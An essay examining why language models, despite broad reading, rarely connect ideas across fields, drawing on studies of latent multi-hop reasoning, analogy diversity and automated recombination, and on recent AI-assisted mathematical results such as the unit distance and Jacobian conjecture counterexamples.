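Wide reading helps an inventor only if the inventor connects ideas from different subjects. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why language models didn't seem to do this. Patel observed that they had memorised most of what people have written but had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person with that much memorised would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom, and would see that this pointed to a cure.

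Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), a post on an economics blog, quotes Patel's question and reports that he had received no good answers. In 2023 its author had joked that models probably had made such connections and people just hadn't asked for them, but this seemed less clear by February 2025. Patel's premise is now out of date, since models have contributed to new results such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. But narrow reading can't explain why models that had read so much connected so little of it, so the question is still worth asking.

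People have made the kind of connection Patel had in mind. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist who was not a doctor, noticed a link between two groups of papers that hardly anyone had cited together. One group reported that fish oil made blood less viscous. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, often had unusually viscous blood. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial three years later found that it helped some patients tolerate cold for longer.

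Swanson had to bring the two ideas to mind together (retrieval), work out how one applied to the other (mapping), and recognise that the result was worth testing (selection). A model could be good at one of these steps and still make no discoveries because it was bad at another.

### Facts learned separately

Researchers can test retrieval with questions that require two facts, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" To answer "Yoko Ono", a model must first identify John Lennon. If it can write out its reasoning (chain of thought), it can write down Lennon's name and then retrieve his wife's name, but if it has to answer immediately, it must do both steps inside the network.

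Models often get such questions right, but the answer may have been in their training data. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues used questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They left out any question whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

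Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, went further by inventing 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on these facts, with each fact in a separate document and phrased in 30 ways. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included questions that combined the two facts, with answers, so that the models could learn how to combine them. The other 243 pairs were for testing.

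The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They could usually say where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The network may have stored the facts in the wrong order, but that can't explain a complete failure to connect them. Information passes through a network's layers once, from first to last. If an early layer stores Hay's birthplace and a later one stores Russ's marriage, the network finds Hay too late to look up where she was born. But facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also tried forcing the right order, by training the earlier layers on marriages and the later ones on birthplaces, and it made almost no difference.

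The models did better than chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document, when both were in the prompt, or when one of the facts was real. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, invented facts, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language or when it was released. The model recalled over 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, but correctly answered only about 20 percent of the questions that needed both. If it had connected every pair of facts it knew, it would have answered about 64 percent.

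Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from using the same name in two roles. The network learns to produce "Hay" as the answer to a question about Russ, and separately learns what to recall when it reads "Hay". The internal representation that produces a name may not work for recalling facts linked to that name. Chain of thought avoids this problem because the model writes the name and then reads it.

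If this is right, models most easily connect facts that people have already put in the same document, and those connections are the least likely to be new. The facts about fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome were in separate papers, just as Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace were in separate documents.

Today's best models usually write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so it matters less than it did if they can't connect facts without doing so. Balesni and colleagues also found signs that the gap between answers with and without written reasoning narrows as models get larger. But the question of where Russ's spouse was born specifies which connection to make, whereas someone asking for a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome doesn't know that blood viscosity is the link. A model has to try many properties of the disease and many substances that might affect them, and written reasoning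 helps only if it happens to include the right ones.

### Five billion pairs

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones. The number of possible combinations grows so quickly that he thought progress would eventually be limited by how many potential ideas people could afford to develop, rather than by the supply of them.

Suppose there are 100 fields with 1,000 ideas each. The number of ways to pair two ideas is

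100,000 × 99,999 / 2 ≈ 5 billion

Only about 50 million of these pairs, or 1 percent, come from a single field, and the other 99 percent span two fields. A specialist in one field has about 500,000 pairs to consider, and someone who knows all 100 fields has 10,000 times as many. This is a good argument for breadth.

But almost all the pairs are useless. If one in a million is valuable, there are about 5,000 valuable pairs, and at $1 a test, finding each one by trying pairs at random would cost about $1 million. Patel's moderately intelligent person, considering one pair per second without sleeping, would need about 158 years to consider all 5 billion pairs. Memorising everything might therefore help a person less than Patel assumed.

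People make the search much smaller by starting with a problem. Comparing one problem with each of the other 99,999 ideas would take about 28 hours at the same speed. They can also reject most ideas without testing them. Suppose a model can judge each pair for one cent, and never rejects a valuable one but sometimes accepts a worthless one. The cost of each valuable idea is then roughly:

| Share of worthless pairs that the model accepts | Cost per find if a test costs $1 | Cost per find if a test costs $10,000 |
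|---|---|---|
| All (no judging) | $1 million | $10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $11,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | $120,000 |

When tests are cheap, better judgement hardly matters once the model can reject most of the worthless pairs, but it matters a great deal when tests are expensive. A clinical trial costs far more than $10,000, so a model that could generate every medical connection in the literature would still need to be extremely good at choosing which ones to test.

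The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a possible answer to Patel. A model with wide knowledge has a huge number of possible connections and no particular reason to consider the right one. Unless someone gives it a problem and it can judge the results well, its breadth mostly gives it more worthless connections to look through.

### What models do with a distant idea

When a model is given both ideas, it doesn't have to retrieve them, so the task tests how well it can map one onto the other. In the study that gave people cacti and pickles as inspiration for new products, Liu and colleagues also tested seven language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The people and the models each produced 1,400 ideas, half from randomly assigned sources and half from unmet needs.

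The researchers had o3 rewrite all 2,800 ideas in the same plain style, so raters would judge the ideas and not the writing. They recruited about 1,000 people to rate the ideas for originality, feasibility, usefulness and whether they deserved investment, and excluded 108 who failed attention checks. Using a model to rewrite the ideas could have favoured the models, but a pilot without rewriting ranked them in the same order.

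Raters found the models' ideas more original than people's on average. With an assigned source, o3 scored 3.83 out of 5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.76, compared with 2.93 for people. Llama 3.3, the lowest-scoring model, got 3.02, which was not reliably higher than people's score. The models' ideas were also more useful on average, though less feasible.

Assigned sources had made people's ideas more original but did not help the models overall. Only o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 benefited, and only when the source was far enough from the product in meaning. Their originality rose by 0.12 points for the more distant half of the pairings and by 0.24 points for the most distant tenth. These small gains come from parts of a single data set and would be worth testing again with new products.

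Liu and colleagues suggest that models have read so much that they already reach fairly distant ideas without help, so a source that would surprise a person might add nothing. But if more reading were the whole explanation, the best models should have gained the least from distant sources, and they did not. Liu and colleagues think o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 may also be better at using a distant idea once they have it.

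People mostly borrowed a source's appearance, while the models more often transferred its structure. When people based a car on a pickle, many proposed green, bumpy paint. A model proposed paint containing tiny capsules of brine that would seal scratches. For a backpack based on a cactus, people suggested thorns to deter thieves, while models suggested fine spines that would collect drinking water from the air.

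The lead author alone scored all 1,400 of these ideas for how much structure they transferred, so the size of the difference depends on one person's judgement. The difference doesn't seem to come only from people making less effort. When the researchers told several models to answer like a lazy person, the models' answers got shorter but still mostly transferred structure. When told to answer like an artist who cared about appearance, the models proposed pickle-green cars too.

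Transferring structure probably helped make the models' ideas practical. Liu and colleagues compared the most original tenth of the ideas that people and models based on assigned sources. The people's and models' ideas were about equally original, but raters scored the models' ideas 0.81 points higher for usefulness.

Mapping therefore doesn't seem to be what holds models back with everyday products. It may be harder in science, because a mapping between two theories can sound convincing and still fail in a calculation, whereas a rater can quickly tell whether a backpack that collects water sounds useful. The experiment also gave each model a pair of ideas, so it doesn't show that a model would have thought of the pair itself.

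### Ten analogies from two subjects

A model can have ideas that are original on average and still keep repeating them. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 language models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. Most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Even models built by different companies often gave very similar answers.

*On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for analogies. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Each model read a sentence or story and was asked for ten creative and diverse analogies. On average, the ten analogies came from only about two subject areas. Grok 4.5 used the most, 3.5, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, used fewer than two. For a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", models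 kept returning to subjects such as a book or a quiet river.

GPT-4o-mini, another language model, sorted the analogies into subjects. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the data and agreed with its sorting 95 percent of the time. How people would do on the same task is less certain. Someone who had to write ten analogies for a proverb might also run out of subjects quickly.

Repetition matters because a search for discoveries depends much more on the best idea than on the average one. Suppose each subject has a 5 percent chance of providing a useful analogy. Ten analogies from ten subjects have about a 40 percent chance of including a useful one, but ten analogies from two subjects have about a 10 percent chance if the analogies within a subject all succeed or fail together. Running a thousand copies of the same model adds little if they all choose the same two subjects.

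This helps explain why Liu and colleagues found models more original than people while other researchers find them repetitive. Liu and colleagues' raters judged ideas one at a time, so a good idea that a model repeated could score well every time. Each participant also gave only ten ideas, so the human ideas drew on the lives of 140 different people.

Shen and colleagues tried to get more variety by changing the prompts and how the models choose their words. GPT-4o-mini tended to rate the analogies from more varied models as worse. Prompts that asked for diversity produced more variety than basic prompts did, but usually worse analogies.

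Shen and colleagues use the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who developed his theory of electromagnetism with analogies from fluids and mechanical systems. If Maxwell had needed to try ten analogies to find a good one, a model limited to two subjects might have missed it. But a person or a program can choose the subjects for the model, as Liu and colleagues did when they assigned sources at random. The model then only has to map one subject onto another, which it seems to do well.

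### Daydreaming

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen proposed automating this in a 2025 essay, *LLM Daydreaming*, which begins with Patel's question. He thinks language models lack two things that human researchers have, one of which is continual learning. He compares a model without it to a person who can't form new memories, and says he knows of nobody with that condition who has produced a major new idea.

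The other is thinking in the background. People have ideas in the shower, or while falling asleep, about problems they weren't consciously considering. A group of connected brain regions, called the default mode network, is more active when people's minds wander. A language model works only when it receives a prompt, so between prompts it doesn't consider whether, for example, a fact about fish might be useful in medicine.

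Gwern's proposed remedy is a program that repeats four steps:

1. It picks two concepts at random from a large store.
2. It asks a model to find a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. It asks a model acting as a critic to score the connection for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. It adds the connections with high scores to the store, where later rounds can combine them with other concepts.

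Because of the last step, the program should not run out of material, since each idea added to a store of 100,000 creates 100,000 new pairs. The step also lets the program find ideas with three or more ingredients without searching for them directly, as long as two of the ingredients make an interesting combination first. Gwern cites a 2021 model by the economist Charles Jones in which recombination can produce a steady stream of innovation even if people find the easiest ideas first.

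Gwern guesses that background thinking might cost up to twenty times as much as the work users ask for, and he doubts that many users would pay that much for an occasional insight. But companies might pay, and then use the results to train cheaper models. They would also have an advantage over competitors, who could copy a model's answers to known questions but would not know which questions had led to its best ideas.

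The critic is a more serious problem. Gwern assumes that ideas are easier to judge than to produce, as it is easier to laugh at a joke than to make one up. But if only one pair in a million is valuable, a critic that wrongly accepts one worthless pair in a thousand will add about 1,000 bad ideas to the store for every good one. Later rounds will combine the bad ideas with each other. Gwern recognises a version of this danger and wonders whether outside experts should review ideas before the program saves them.

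### A test of recombination

*Discovery by Dreaming* (Zahn, Evans and Eagleman, 2026) draws on research about memory and dreams to study two systems that recombine knowledge from different fields. One of them, Sapience, is close to Gwern's proposal, though the study wasn't designed to test it. Sapience stores short claims from scientific papers, puts claims from different fields into the same prompt, asks a version of Claude to look for shared mechanisms, and saves the connections. One such connection is that some drugs take effect suddenly once enough molecules act together, much as some materials change state.

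The researchers tested Sapience on five pairs of fields with known connections and, as a control, on five random pairs. A language model judge accepted the connections for all five real pairs and at most one random pair. With so few pairs, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

Other results from the same study suggest that the judge wasn't very reliable. It accepted nearly all the connections Sapience found, including connections within a single field, so Zahn and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim about the system's accuracy. In another test, it accepted as genuine 47 percent of the connections behind real historical discoveries and 44 percent of the connections between fields the researchers had chosen as unrelated.

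Zahn and colleagues thought those fields had too much in common, so they tried again with less likely pairs, such as medieval history and the motion of galaxies, or music theory and marine biology. The judge then accepted only 9 percent, a clear improvement but still far too many for Gwern's program. If one pair in a million were valuable, a critic that accepted 47 percent of the good pairs and 9 percent of the bad ones would keep about 190,000 bad ideas for every good one.

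Zahn and colleagues found one possible way to narrow the search. They compared ideas from 50,000 papers using software that turns text into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. The 35 historical connections they could evaluate ranked around the top 0.2 percent for similarity among pairs of ideas from different fields. If future discoveries also fell in that group, a program would only need to check about 10 million of the 5 billion pairs. But the researchers chose famous connections that had already succeeded, and two ideas are much easier to describe in similar words once someone has found the link between them.

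The other system, DREAMS, changes a model's weights. The researchers further trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, with or without material that joined different fields. The copy with that material scored 5.6 percentage points higher on a set of varied tasks. Random pairings of the same material raised the score by only 1.7 points, so the particular connections seemed to matter.

This gain is hard to interpret. A language model scored the answers, and when the researchers checked its scores with a second model, the two agreed only a little more often than chance. The gain was 3.5 points by the second model's scores. Some of the original gain came from the model getting stuck repeating the same lines less often. The same training did not help Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, and it made a model from Mistral worse.

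The small model improved by 14.5 points on a test of school mathematics, which needed no judge because the answers were numbers. This suggests the training helped, but solving familiar kinds of problem more reliably is very different from making a discovery.

The study doesn't show that either system found a connection people didn't already know. The version of Claude in Sapience had probably read about the historical discoveries, and may have remembered the connections instead of working them out. Zahn and colleagues say that a better test would be to give a system only what scientists knew before a certain date and see whether it could predict the connections they made afterwards.

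Even a system that passed that test would need some way to check its ideas. In mathematics, software can check a formal proof with little computation and almost no error, so a daydreaming program could have a great many bad ideas and still be useful. In medicine, the only way to find out whether Swanson was right was to give people fish oil for several weeks and then have them put their hands in cold water.

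## What AI systems have discovered, and where the ideas came from

The most striking discoveries by language models have been in mathematics, where a computer can easily check a proof. What they imply for the breadth-of-experience objection depends on who chose each problem, what the system contributed, whether its main idea came from another field, and who checked the result.

### Unit distances

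In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that a longer distance, one that occurs in many directions, became the unit. The distance √1105 works well because 1105 is a sum of two squares in four ways:

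1105 = 4² + 33² = 9² + 32² = 12² + 31² = 23² + 24²

Swapping the two numbers and changing their signs gives 32 grid points at this distance from any given point, so a large enough grid has about 16n pairs. The number 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17, and each of these primes leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by more primes of this kind gives more directions but requires a larger grid, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could have many more pairs than this, and most specialists believed him.

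In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had proved Erdős wrong. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. With that value, the construction gives more pairs than Erdős's grid, but only when n is enormous.

The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes, while the model kept the primes fixed and used more and more complicated number systems. These systems contain many numbers of size exactly 1, and each such number gives a direction in which two points can be one unit apart. The points of such a system form a lattice in a space of many dimensions, and the construction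 projects part of that lattice onto the plane. The construction needs infinitely many of these systems whose points don't become too thinly spread. Algebraic number theorists had known how to build them since the 1960s, but hardly anyone expected them to matter for points in the plane.

OpenAI ran the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, so people chose the question. Nine mathematicians then checked the proof, shortened it, and added comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, describes the conjecture as the first famous open problem, at least in his mathematical circles, that AI solved with no human intervention after receiving the problem.

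According to Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, a human discoverer would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, think other number systems were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory (a branch of algebraic number theory) to see that existing results would finish the job. Only the last of these is clearly a matter of breadth, even though the discovery looks like the kind of leap that wide knowledge should make possible.

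Jacob Tsimerman had the relevant knowledge and came close. He had tried to build a counterexample from other number systems and thought of making them increasingly complicated, but he didn't pursue this because such constructions are hard to keep track of and often fail. Sawin adds that the obvious first step, replacing the Gaussian integers with any other single system of the right kind, only reproduces Erdős's result, so it gives no sign that a sequence of systems would do better. Tsimerman thinks AI's advantage may be that it can work on such constructions for longer without getting overwhelmed.

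The two fields were also closer than they first appear. Alon and colleagues point out that mathematicians had already used the same number systems to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that a group of experts with the right specialities could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's proof. But without that proof, they would have had no particular reason to get together and look for one.

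According to Arul Shankar, who read the model's chain of thought, the model spent most of its effort trying to disprove the conjecture and went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics. When it reached the crucial idea, it worked out the proof methodically. This partly answers Patel's question about why models don't connect what they know. Given a definite problem and plenty of time, this model did connect two subjects, by trying many possibilities.

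Wood also warns that a published success doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' theory, a model that makes discoveries must also make false claims, so we would expect many such failures.

### Measuring a leap by its hints

Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, which he expected would take a major new idea. He was relieved to learn that it had instead found a counterexample, which he could imagine a computer doing by trying lots of things and getting lucky.

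To make this more precise, he suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints that an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert needs time t to follow them, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because someone without the hints could try every possible sequence of k bits. Ten bits of hints allow 1,024 possibilities, and forty bits allow about a trillion. Gowers would count a surprising hint as longer, since people are less likely to try it.

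For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. That hint is only one bit, but it is worth more than usual because almost nobody expected a counterexample. A later hint would be to try a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Gowers admits that he is speculating wildly, but he guesses that the full list of hints would be fairly short. He thinks the list would be much longer for a related result by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, which settled how few different distances n points can have, because their proof used several surprising ideas.

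On this measure, a proof involves a creative leap if it needs long or surprising hints. Breadth reduces the number of hints needed, because an expert who already knows a theorem doesn't need it pointed out, and speed lets a machine try more of the remaining possibilities. But every ten extra bits of hints multiply the search by about a thousand, so a machine relying on breadth and speed alone would soon reach a limit. Gowers sees no obvious sign that models search less efficiently than people, and he expects them to soon solve problems that mathematicians can't dismiss as easier than they looked.

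### A counterexample without an explanation

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and produces another list by adding and multiplying them. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches space near each point, and a value of zero means it flattens space there. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put in its modern form in 1939, was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first. This is easy to prove in one dimension, because a polynomial with a constant, nonzero slope is a straight line.

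On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone who knows some algebra can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

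Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem to Alpöge, but it's much less clear where the solution came from. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) argues that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. More than a thousand coefficients have to cancel for the determinant to be constant, but each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

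Tao's explanation starts from the fact that multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any one of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same cubic. But if you know one pair and change the cubic slightly, you can tell which root belongs to which factor. Multiplication is therefore reversible near each point without being reversible overall, which is what a counterexample requires. The difficult part is restricting multiplication to a three-dimensional set that polynomial changes of variable can turn into ordinary space. Tao found a set that works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

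This explanation uses familiar algebra, but Tao and others worked it out afterwards, and Claude may have taken a different route. van den Essen, who has worked on the problem since 1985, writes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example. According to a forum post, *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation* (SonOfLilit), nobody had published the model's chain of thought three days after the announcement. SonOfLilit had one copy of Claude write hints from the known answer and another copy try to follow them. This experiment can show that a route exists, but not that Claude originally took it.

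Some mathematicians were disappointed for the same reason. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Mathew says it would be nice to have a story that explains the result. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, thought the result mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials". Still, Gao (2026) built on it in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, using a geometric explanation by another mathematician, Speyer, to construct counterexamples in every dimension above two, with some help from Claude in the proofs.

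### Three Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems. One asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that follows the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow, can break down in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that it can, with a version for the proof-checking program Lean, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the proof, a smooth outside force drives a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex shrinks and spins faster and faster.

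According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and responded by setting an unreleased model to work on all six that remained open. The effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 and took about 88 hours. The agents produced roughly 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes alone. By the estimate that Liu and colleagues cite, that is about 57 times as many words as a person encounters by the age of 60.

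The rumour probably came from the work of Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. According to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they had spent almost a year on closely related problems with the help of Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Their result concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI's agents also solved a problem about the Euler equations before moving on to Navier–Stokes, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

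Buckmaster had put all the drafts for the project into Codex, and he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on them. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before it was public, but it accepts that its models may have benefited from anonymised records of what the two mathematicians did with its products. So we can't tell how far the main ideas were the model's own.

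Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned little from its 166 dense pages. Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, said everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next of the problems to be solved. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

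OpenAI's next claim was about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium Prize problem is to prove that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI said in October that a model had proved the first part. In November, five outside physicists confirmed that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

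The main ideas in this proof came from the same field. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the model did an enormous amount of skilled work in a direction that a person had already chosen. Witten knows of no similar groundwork for the second part of the problem, and guesses that its solution is pretty far off. That part would better test whether AI can supply the missing idea.

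On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including some he said he couldn't yet explain. On the same day he and Buckmaster published a Navier–Stokes proof for a fluid with no outside force acting on it.

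Reports of the checks on the Riemann proof are hard to reconcile. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported on 22 November that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified it. Three days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the two teams was known to have confirmed that the Lean statements for either proof match the real problems. A person has to check that match, because Lean can only confirm that the code proves the statement as written. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99 percent certain that the Riemann proof was correct. The new Navier–Stokes proof also depends on a numerical certificate that its authors had not yet released.

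### A hypothesis about bacteria

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in 2025, uses several agents based on Gemini models to propose, criticise and rank scientific hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA get into many different species of bacteria, and they gave the system the same question. In two days it produced a list of hypotheses, and the top one matched their unpublished answer. Their answer was that the DNA takes tails from various viruses that infect bacteria, and that each kind of tail lets it enter different hosts.

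New Scientist later reported that the material the team gave the system included their own 2023 paper on how this DNA takes tails from viruses to spread. Penadés said that all the pieces of the answer had already been published separately and that the system had put them together. Combining them was useful, and models trained on separate facts often fail to do this when they can't write out their reasoning. But the team had chosen the question and done most of the work of bringing the pieces together, and the team's own experiments had shown that the answer was right.

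### Boden's three kinds

Boden's distinction between combination, exploration and transformation helps in comparing these results, though several are hard to classify.

| Result | Main source of the ideas | Likely kind | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Algebraic number theory | Combination | Could also be an extension of Erdős's grid |
| Jacobian conjecture | Unknown | Exploration | Nobody has published how Claude found it |
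| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | Work on fluid equations | Exploration | Few people understand the proof, and its origins are in dispute |
| Yang–Mills, first part | Balaban's work | Exploration | OpenAI has not released the written proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge's approach and Claude's steps | Unclear | Alpöge can't yet explain some of the steps |
| Spread of DNA between bacteria | Earlier papers, including the team's own | Combination | The system may have needed only the 2023 paper |

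The mathematicians disagree most about unit distances. Bloom calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's, which would make it exploration. Shankar thinks it changes the approach quite a bit, because it varies the number system, whereas Erdős varied the primes. He also credits the model with original and ingenious ideas. His account is closer to transformation, but the new approach was already familiar in parts of number theory.

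None of these results is clearly a transformation, perhaps partly because mathematicians had already stated the questions in existing terms. Such questions can still lead to new ways of thinking. In the 1830s Évariste Galois developed much of what became group theory to explain which equations can be solved by a formula. If the long AI proofs contain anything comparable, mathematicians may need years to find it.

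### Research ideas before and after testing

These cases are all successes, so they are weak evidence of how good a model's typical idea is. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared models and people more systematically in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced language models, to propose research projects, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose others on the same topics. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from the model, rated its ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average and the researchers' ideas 4.84. They rated the model's ideas slightly less feasible than the researchers'.

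The researchers were probably not at their best, because most of them thought of an idea on the spot. The model also repeated itself. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on a topic were distinct, the same lack of variety that Shen and colleagues found in analogies.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested whether ideas from the first study worked by randomly assigning them to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying out a project and writing a short paper about it. Reviewers then rated the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the human ideas ended up ahead on several.

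The second study is a better guide to discovery, because an idea counts as a discovery only if it survives a test. Its results fit Boden's warning that AI would have more trouble judging ideas than generating them. But 43 projects in one field is a small sample, and the model is now old. The model also had no chance to run its own experiments and drop the ideas that failed.

Even experts find it hard to judge whether an idea is new. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 AI-generated research documents. The experts found that 24 percent of the documents closely paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. Reviewers who aren't looking for a source may mistake an unfamiliar idea for a new one, and a model trained on so much text can produce many old ideas that its reviewers haven't seen.

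### Questions that nobody has asked

Thomas Wolf, a founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks models are better at answering questions than at asking new ones. In *The Einstein AI Model* (2025), he writes that he got top marks as a student but then found he was a fairly average researcher, because he wasn't good at asking questions his teachers hadn't thought of. Copernicus, for example, had to doubt what every astronomer of his time had learned. Wolf fears that current methods will produce "yes-men on servers", and calls for tests of whether a model can challenge its own training data.

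The unit distance result is a partial answer to him. Almost everything specialists had written about the conjecture presumably treated it as probably true, yet the model spent most of its time trying to disprove it. But Erdős had asked the question, and people chose the problem in every other case here too. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions, because the ones they ask are boring, obviously true or obviously false. Gowers guesses that they will soon be good at it.

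Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg make a related argument in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They claim that a language model trained on the texts available before the Wright brothers first flew in 1903 would have rejected the idea of powered flight. Eminent scientists had argued that it was impossible or impractical, and that October The New York Times had suggested that it might take one million to ten million years to achieve.

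Felin and Holweg think the Wrights succeeded because they believed something that the existing evidence didn't support, and used this belief to decide what evidence to look for. The Wrights divided the problem of flight into lift, propulsion and steering. When the published figures for lift proved unreliable, they built a wind tunnel and measured lift themselves.

A model's output doesn't have to match the majority view in its sources. The same texts described Otto Lilienthal's glider flights and included the views of plenty of people who thought powered flight was possible, and a model can work on an idea that it rates as unlikely, as OpenAI's did with unit distances. But unlike a mathematician, who can refute an expert consensus by reasoning alone, the Wrights had to measure lift. A model confined to the library of 1902 might have produced a good plan for an aeroplane, but it could not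 have found out which figures for lift were wrong. The Wrights' example is therefore better evidence that an inventor has to run experiments than that a model can't go beyond its sources.

### Training a model on the past

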